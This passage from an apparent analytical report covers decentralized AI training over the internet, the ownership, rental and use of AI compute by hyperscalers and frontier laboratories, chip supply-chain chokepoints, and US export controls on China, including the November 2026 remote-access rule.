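Cruz puts the training speed at about 65 percent of what the same chips would reach in one data center. That figure excludes the pauses in which the three copies combined their weights, about 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training. With the pauses, the speed drops to about 53 percent. Macrocosmos could reduce the time lost to pauses by combining the weights less often or by compressing them.

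Covenant-72B and Orion-100B show that the internet can replace part of the interconnect between data-center chips. Neither run used consumer devices, and Orion's typical upload speed of 856 Mb/s was 14 times that of a home connection.

### Gaming cards and home computers

Pluralis-8B comes closer to training at home. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributors' machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time. Of these machines, 55 percent had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of main memory and a 200 Mb/s download speed.

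Many of these machines were probably not home PCs. The median contributor had 504 GB of main memory, while gaming PCs usually have 16 to 64 GB. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages itself, and those two stages had 30 percent of the combined compute. It supplied four machines for each of the five stages in between.

Training continued while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a single cluster. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable contributors but not the effect of compression. It also covered less than half as many steps.

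The network's combined peak speed equaled that of about 40 H100s. It processed 63 percent as much text as an H100 cluster with the same peak speed, so it did the work of about 25 H100s. It performed 3.1 × 10²² operations in total, 1/16,000 of the number used to train Grok 4. At the network's rate, repeating Grok 4's training would take nearly 1,800 years.

CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, asks participants to train a shared model on their own computers. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes a model with 658 million parameters that starts from random weights. Its training state needs about 10.5 GB, so it fits on a single gaming card. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter, or 13 billion tokens:

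6 × 658 million × 13 billion = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

One RTX 5090 could do this in about a week. The project can therefore test whether people will take part and whether the software works, but so far it only produces a model that a member could train alone.

Larger companies have also considered training AI on home computers. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train on Their Idle* (2026) describes a patent under which gamers could earn rewards for letting AI train on their idle PCs. The article raises concerns about privacy, security and wear on the hardware. The patent doesn't mean Microsoft will build such a network.

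### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Scattered machines are better suited to improving an existing model than to training one from scratch. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) tested continued training of open-weight models over slow connections. Compared with uncompressed training on the same connections, compressing the activations made training up to 9 times as fast, and compressing the data-parallel traffic as well made it more than 40 times as fast. The resulting models matched or beat those trained without compression.

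Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines even better, because contributors can generate attempts at tasks with a version of the model that is a few updates old while the latest weights download. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined attempts from more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. But the company trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralized cluster.

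### Growth and the remaining gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year. Frontier training compute grew only fivefold per year, but the largest frontier runs still used about 1,000 times as much. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

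| Run | Main hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4's total relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 135 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Gaming, workstation and L40S cards | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times |
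| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times |

The more recent runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, or a little less than fivefold growth per year. At that rate, internet training wouldn't catch up. The 20-fold trend started from tiny runs, whose compute is much easier to multiply.

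Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's network could have trained a model 8 times as large with better compression, which would mean sending only some of the changes to the model's weights and using fewer bits for them. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, so the larger run would use 64 times as much compute. Exchanging the changes while computation continues, as Streaming DiLoCo does, would allow another 4-fold increase in compute. The total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

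### Memory and trust

Splitting a model by layer works on home PCs only if each layer fits on one machine. At 16 bytes per parameter, each of Llama's layers needs 51 GB, more memory than an RTX 5090 has. Pluralis got around this kind of limit by keeping the optimizer state in the PC's main memory. The same approach would leave only about 13 GB of weights and gradients on the card for each Llama layer. But a layer of DeepSeek-V3 has about 11 billion parameters, and their weights and gradients take up 44 GB, which is still too much for the card.

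Ryabinin and Gusev propose putting different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different volunteers' computers. If one computer doesn't respond, the others continue without its expert. This solves the memory problem but creates a lot of traffic. If each token went to eight experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, a home PC would take about 8 seconds per layer to send 512 tokens, even at 16 bits per number. The method would need strong compression of the kind Pluralis uses between stages.

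An open network also has to deal with contributors who send useless or harmful updates. During Covenant-72B's training, a validator program applied a sample of the updates to the model and checked whether the loss fell. It also tested whether an update helped more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text, which made it harder to earn rewards by copying someone else's work. The software scaled down unusually large updates so that no contributor could dominate the average.

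Pluralis relied more on central control. Its admission service checked that contributors ran unmodified software, and only the company's own machines averaged the weights. These precautions worked with dozens of contributors, but neither run tested them with thousands. Macrocosmos's first open network, in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The company used only rented machines for Orion-100B. Epoch AI still expects engineers to overcome both unreliable hardware and untrustworthy contributors.

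### How much compute could contributors supply?

Epoch AI considers the supply of compute a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. It uses Folding@home, which peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, as one guide to what volunteers might provide. A network that fast could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about half the total used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This assumes that the volunteers' machines would be as productive in training as in simulating proteins, and that the peak would last the whole run.

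Paying contributors could attract more hardware. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion. That much money could build a gigawatt-scale AI data center able to perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in one training run, six times the total used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's own specialized chips can't train AI models, however, and most of them are in professional facilities rather than homes.

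Far fewer people tried to join Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that requested access, and 208 of them got in at least once. The limit of 60 contributors at a time kept many out, so the network could have been larger. But even 612 RTX 5090s would equal only about 260 H100s.

Adding contributors also makes training less efficient when each trains a separate copy. Epoch AI calculates from the DiLoCo experiments that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as many operations as a centralized one to produce an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and splitting each copy among many contributors would reduce the number of copies.

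Epoch AI expects training over the internet to remain behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. Many proposals to regulate AI by monitoring large data centers are based on the same assumption. Companies that can afford a frontier run have little reason to train over the internet, because they can build data centers that do the same work more efficiently.

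## Who owns compute and who uses it

Few companies own data centers large enough for a frontier training run, and two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the chips they use. A claim that a company "controls" an amount of compute can therefore mean, among other things, that it owns the chips or that it uses chips owned by others.

### Owning, operating, renting and using

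An owner holds title to the chips and can sell or lease them. An operator runs the data center. It supplies the power, maintains the network and assigns machines to jobs, so it can also switch the machines off. A renter pays to run its own programs on someone else's chips and decides what those programs do until the contract ends. A model's user sends it prompts and gets answers, often without knowing which chips produced them.

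| | Owns chips | Operates them | Rents chips | Uses a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, including TPUs of its own design | Yes | Some | Yes, its own |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Very few | Mostly leave this to cloud companies | Yes, nearly all they use | Yes, their own |
| xAI | Yes, most of what it uses | Yes | Little | Yes, its own |
| A person with a laptop | Only the laptop | Only the laptop | No | Yes, a frontier model at a distance or a small one at home |

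Google as a company fills every role, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only the compute that Google allocates to it. A person with a laptop can fully control a small open-weight model but has no control over the chips used for a frontier model.

xAI was the simplest case until SpaceX acquired it and began renting out some of its data centers. SpaceX still owns the chips in Colossus 1, the older of the two large sites in Memphis, but Anthropic now decides what they compute.

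GPUs can be rented out more than once. Microsoft rents GPUs owned by the cloud company CoreWeave, then rents them out to its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45 and 20 percent of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

Several parties can also share ownership of a data center. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centers and will own part of Meta's Hyperion. Other companies have pledged data centers as collateral for loans. Epoch AI credits all these sites to the technology company, and rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It warns readers not to use its numbers for financial analysis.

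### How five companies came to 71 percent

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies. Epoch AI counts five (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and estimates that they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Google alone had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The largest holdings at the end of 2025 were roughly as follows:

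| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 |
| Amazon | 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.3 |
| Oracle | 1.0 |
| All Chinese companies together | 1.1 |
| Everyone else | 4.6 |
| World | 20 |

No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI works backward from sales:

1. It estimates how many chips of each kind the makers sold, mainly from their revenue and prices.
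2. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies.
3. It divides Nvidia's chips among customers using Nvidia's statements and analysts' estimates. Nvidia says that about half of its data-center revenue comes from hyperscalers.
4. It checks the result against each company's capital spending.
5. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, then reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of results.

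Analysts put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, for example. Data-center products brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought nothing else:

19 percent ÷ 0.88 = about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales.

In the fourth step, Epoch AI raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 percent to about 13 percent. At 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending, which seems unlikely during an AI boom.

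Google's estimated total ranges from 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's from 1.9 to 2.8 million. Some of this error is shared between owners. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, most of the totals are too low, so the shares are probably more reliable than the totals. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether Amazon or Meta owned more.

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the five hyperscalers. Google's own chips, called TPUs, could still raise the share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 40 percent of all the compute Google owned nine months earlier. But Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, so Google may not own all of these.

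Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a similar share, 67 percent, of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. But that figure measures something else, because it includes cloud services that don't involve AI and leaves out what the three providers use themselves.

### Smaller owners and uncounted chips

"Everyone else" consists largely of neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data centers and probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025. The category also includes research laboratories and companies that buy their own chips.

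Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest. Such projects made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than governments appear to own most of the hardware.

Epoch AI's count leaves out consumer devices such as gaming cards, phones and laptops, as well as chips for self-driving cars. Including them would lower the hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power by an unknown amount. Epoch AI also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which they make in far smaller numbers than Google or Amazon do.

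Timing adds another error, because makers usually book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data center, so some of the 20 million H100-equivalents were not yet working at the end of 2025.

The standard count's most disputed omission from China's total is chips that reached the country in breach of US export rules. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. They are presumably counted under other owners. Adding the median would raise China's share from about 5 percent to nearly 9 percent.

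*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. This would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the 945 per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia chips in late 2025. The estimate is from December 2026 and may include chips that arrived after the period Epoch AI's range covers, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

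### How much the leading developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of use as well as ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and counts the compute they used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own statement of its power capacity |
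| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's holdings and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's holdings and an estimate of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Estimates of its data centers' capacity |

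OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The amount of compute this represents depends on the age of the chips. In Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales in each year.

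OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents. This nearly matches the estimate from the other method, which has different weaknesses, so the estimate for OpenAI is the best-supported of the larger ones.

Anthropic's figure is less certain. The memo put its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because Amazon's and Google's chips cost it less than Nvidia's. OpenAI also wrote the memo for its own investors, who would want to know how far ahead of Anthropic it was.

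For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with everything Google owns and narrows it down. About 69 percent of Google's chips were probably installed and running. Google says that around half of its compute for machine learning serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of the cloud half, because customers can rent Gemini there, and 57 percent of the internal half:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35 percent + 0.5 × 57 percent = 46 percent

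4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

Google has published only one of these inputs, the split between cloud and internal use. DeepMind could have had far more compute than OpenAI or only slightly more than half as much, so the order of the first two rows in the table is very weak evidence of which had more.

### What the rest of the world's compute does

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of all the chips sold. Chips in operation are a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share would then be 38 or 51 percent. The 51 percent figure is slightly too high, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates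 for Google and Meta. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the compute in operation, but this is not certain.

Much of the remainder runs recommender systems, which pick the posts and ads in social media feeds. Many of these systems are now large Transformers. Industry commentators estimated in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs were used for this. Google has an advertising business of similar size, as well as search, maps and translation.

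Cloud providers rent another large part to developers outside the top five and to companies that serve open-weight models. Some of it runs models for images, sound, biology or robotics. The remainder also includes compute used by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, because all five companies in the table are American. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these uses.

Some of the remainder also serves frontier models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the estimates cover only part of that work. Counting the rest could raise the frontier share of world compute by up to 5 percentage points.

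The remainder could also shrink quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent between them and both trends continue:

share after n years = 20 percent × (4/3)ⁿ.

In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, not a forecast, the two companies would reach 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. As they approached the limit, they could grow only as fast as chip production, and spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even so, because both companies mostly rent their chips, use could become much more concentrated without any change in who owns them.

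### Contracts between laboratories and clouds

OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, and told a court that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. The best-documented agreements of other developers are these:

| Renter | Supplier | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Expansion by several gigawatts, with 1 gigawatt of Trainium chips due in 2026 |
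| Anthropic | Google | Expansion by several gigawatts |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion through 2031 |
| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years |
| Meta | Nebius | $3 billion over five years |

Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The SpaceX deal could cost Anthropic more than twice the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on all its cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium. Meta's deal with CoreWeave comes to about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes Meta pays $1.34 per hour for each H100-equivalent, and at that price the deal would rent about 200,000 of them.

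Several of these suppliers compete with their customers. Google sells compute to Anthropic and Meta while its DeepMind laboratory develops Gemini, and SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and Google while it develops Grok. Any of these suppliers can refuse to sell more capacity and keep it for its own laboratory.

Once a contract is running, control of the compute depends on its terms. Epoch AI's account of the deals gives their capacity, price and length, but not the conditions under which either side may cancel or suspend service. It reports that OpenAI mostly signs long-term contracts, so the chips stay available to it for several years. A long contract protects the renter against losing capacity and the cloud provider against losing revenue, but it also commits the renter to keep paying for chips after better ones come out.

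A laboratory that rents capacity directly can move it from serving customers to training a new model, but it may not be able to redirect the chips a cloud company uses to sell access to the laboratory's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI has itself. OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue until a renegotiation in April 2026 and has received none since.

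Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to its Claude models. It counts all the revenue as its own and passes a share back to the cloud company. Epoch AI therefore includes this compute in Anthropic's total, but leaves the compute Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total. Including or excluding this compute changes each developer's estimate by 10 to 25 percent.

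AI developers and their compute suppliers can depend on each other. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or some 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated compute. If Amazon withdrew it, no other supplier could easily replace that much capacity at short notice. But Anthropic may have used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size.

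Anthropic became less dependent on Amazon and Google in 2026 by adding CoreWeave and SpaceX as compute suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reportedly considered owning more of their compute, though they could still pay a cloud company to house and run the machines.

### Where the chips are

The newest data by country come from customs records. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so these records show where most of them go next. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, and the remaining 18 percent in all other countries.

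The US share is growing. It reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data. The report adds that China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 percent by computing power. The average chip in China therefore has about half the speed of the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51.

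Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The 72 percent located in the US and the 71 percent owned by hyperscalers are different sets of chips. Hyperscalers own data centers abroad, and other companies own many of the chips in the United States. Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, and neither the ownership figures nor Epoch AI's smuggling estimates include this rented compute.

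Most countries have few advanced accelerators or none. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) maps where large cloud companies offer AI chips and sorts countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished models, and "compute deserts" have no such chips. The map covers only public clouds, so it misses private sites such as Colossus. It also dates from 2024, and companies have built a great deal since.

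People in a compute desert can still use frontier models that run in distant data centers, but their government has no data center within its borders to inspect or regulate. Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that countries with compute could gain the kind of outsized influence that oil producers have had, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

A country that hosts data centers doesn't necessarily control their compute either. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权*, break a country's "compute sovereignty" into three parts: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip vendors. If Microsoft owns a data center in Spain and fills it with Nvidia chips, the compute is on Spanish territory, but the owner and the chip vendor are both American.

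The same split between territory and ownership appears throughout the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain but that only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. The Swiss government can regulate a company's headquarters and the Vietnamese government can regulate a factory, but Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory alone gives a government control.

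## Who can withhold compute

A company can have great power over AI compute without owning any of it. ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines for chip factories, runs no AI data centers, but Nvidia's and Google's accelerators couldn't exist without its machines. Cloud companies, utilities and governments can also cut someone off. How much the target loses depends on what they withhold:

| What they withhold | Who can do it | What the target keeps | How fast it hurts |
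|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Suppliers, and governments that license exports | Every chip it already has | Over months or years |
| Rented access | Cloud companies, and governments that regulate them | Its own chips, and copies of its models stored elsewhere | Within days, unless it finds another supplier |
| The operation of chips already running | Data-center operators, utilities, and governments with authority over the site | Chips at other sites | At once |

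An embargo on new chips works mainly by shrinking a country's share of the world's AI compute. The world's total tripled in 2025. If it tripled again while a country with 9 percent of it could add nothing, that country's share would fall to 3 percent within a year, though the country could still do everything it had done before.

### From the lithography machine to the data center

An accelerator passes through several industries before it reaches a data center. The replacement times below are rough estimates based on past projects.

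| Step | Leading supplier | Alternatives | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, 100% of the most advanced machines | None | A decade or more |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and nearly all frontier accelerators | Samsung, Intel | 1–2 years to move a design, 4–5 to build a factory |
| Packaging | TSMC, most advanced AI packages | ASE, Amkor, Intel | 1–2 years |
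| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 60% in mid-2025 | Micron and Samsung, about 20% each | 1–3 years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 60% of installed AI compute at the end of 2025 | Google, Amazon, AMD | Months to 3 years |
| Networking | Nvidia, nearly all InfiniBand and about a quarter of data-center Ethernet switch sales in mid-2025 | Broadcom and others | Months to 2 years |

Lithography uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until 2019. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. According to a news investigation from December 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. People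 close to the project expected it to do so around 2030. Without EUV machines, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older ones and expose each layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes chips that other companies design. Its first factory in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to mass production, even though TSMC already knew the process. A customer that wants to switch to Samsung or Intel must first adapt its design to a different process. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is easier to expand, and TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024.

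Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and they can't easily replace one another. Samsung reportedly needed about a year and a half to get one version of its memory approved for Nvidia's accelerators. The companies' market shares can therefore change a lot with each new generation of chips.

Nvidia is easier to replace than its suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it could shift work away from Nvidia within months if Google and Amazon had chips to spare. But all three depend on TSMC and the same memory makers, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google is still exposed to a shortage at TSMC.

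The United States, in turn, depends on China for some networking hardware. Chinese manufacturers, led by InnoLight, make many of the optical transceivers that connect switches in American data centers, and China could restrict their export.

Few suppliers would turn away a paying customer on their own initiative, so when they do, a government has usually required it. The United States claims authority even over chips made abroad if their production depends on American technology. The newest US rule keeps this worldwide reach, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

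### Which chips the United States lets China buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export license. It rates them by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

H100 and H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for weaker chips case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. The Compute Law Blog gives the limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second. The H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, is below both limits, and the B200 is above both.

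The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) protect American buyers as well as national security. For every two chips of a given model that go to US customers, the maker may send at most one to China and Macau. Chinese orders must not take factory capacity away from chips for US customers. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

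The H200 was still on the case-by-case list in early December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Blackwell chips, which include the B200, are one generation newer.

### The rule of November 19

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent remote access to chips they couldn't buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a customer in Beijing use them.

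The new rule, which took effect on November 19, largely closes this route. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as keeping companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. In chips, the threshold is:

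12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so renting a cluster of that size would require a license. The license threshold restricts inference less than training. A company with 758 H100s could run 47 copies of Llama 3.1 405B and serve about 2,350 conversations of 8,192 tokens at once.

Splitting a training run among several smaller sites may not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. This seems to cover an operator that spreads one run over its own sites. It is less clear whether it covers a customer who rents from several unrelated operators and uses a low-communication method such as DiLoCo.

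The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions. US companies can still receive chips in those five countries if the exporters file monthly reports, and Chinese companies can still rent compute for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

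| Route to American chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Direct sale of H200s to China | License possible, case by case |
| Direct sale of Blackwell chips to China | License required, and BIS refuses nearly all applications |
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | License required |
| Rental of more than 12 million TPP abroad | License required, with 90 days to apply for existing data centers |
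| Rental of less than that | No license required under the new rule |

The 90 days end on February 17, 2027. A data center that keeps serving Chinese customers above the threshold without a license risks "future export restrictions". BIS can't switch off chips in a Malaysian data center, so it has to threaten the operator's supply of new ones. That threat is much stronger against a company that wants to keep growing than against one that already has all the chips it wants. Stan adds that Washington could penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

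Operators may challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable", and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### The measures before Congress

Congress could make the restrictions harder for a president to relax. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

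Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on December 8. The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allied countries to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. He also said lawmakers had softened the equipment measure.

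The House had not yet voted when the text came out. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a better chance of becoming law than they would as separate bills.

### Moonshot without overseas chips

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that the gap between releases would grow to a year or longer if it lost all access to rented overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

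If the time between releases depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its compute abroad:

time between releases = compute needed ÷ compute available per month.

This is a rough inference. Some development work doesn't speed up with more chips, so the overseas share would have to be larger. Moonshot could also keep to its schedule by training smaller models.

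The report relies on unnamed sources and describes what Moonshot expects if access ends completely, which hadn't happened. Chinese companies may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until 2027, but it is a secondary account of the same news.

The effect of the chip rule is hard to isolate, as the case of a second Chinese developer, Z.AI, shows. The Business Times' sources say Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, which Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes as a way to undercut the chip controls. The new rule could delay the model further, to the first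 quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models three or four times as large.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two pressures as a combined threat to Chinese developers. The evidence on Moonshot suggests a milder threat, since a company that releases a major model once a year is slower but still competing.

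The rule has also affected the owners of the overseas data centers. The Business Times reports that Asian operators have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, so Moonshot's American competitors may well end up renting the chips it can't. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. That fall is consistent with a large group of customers having to leave, though rental prices move for many reasons.

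### China's own chips

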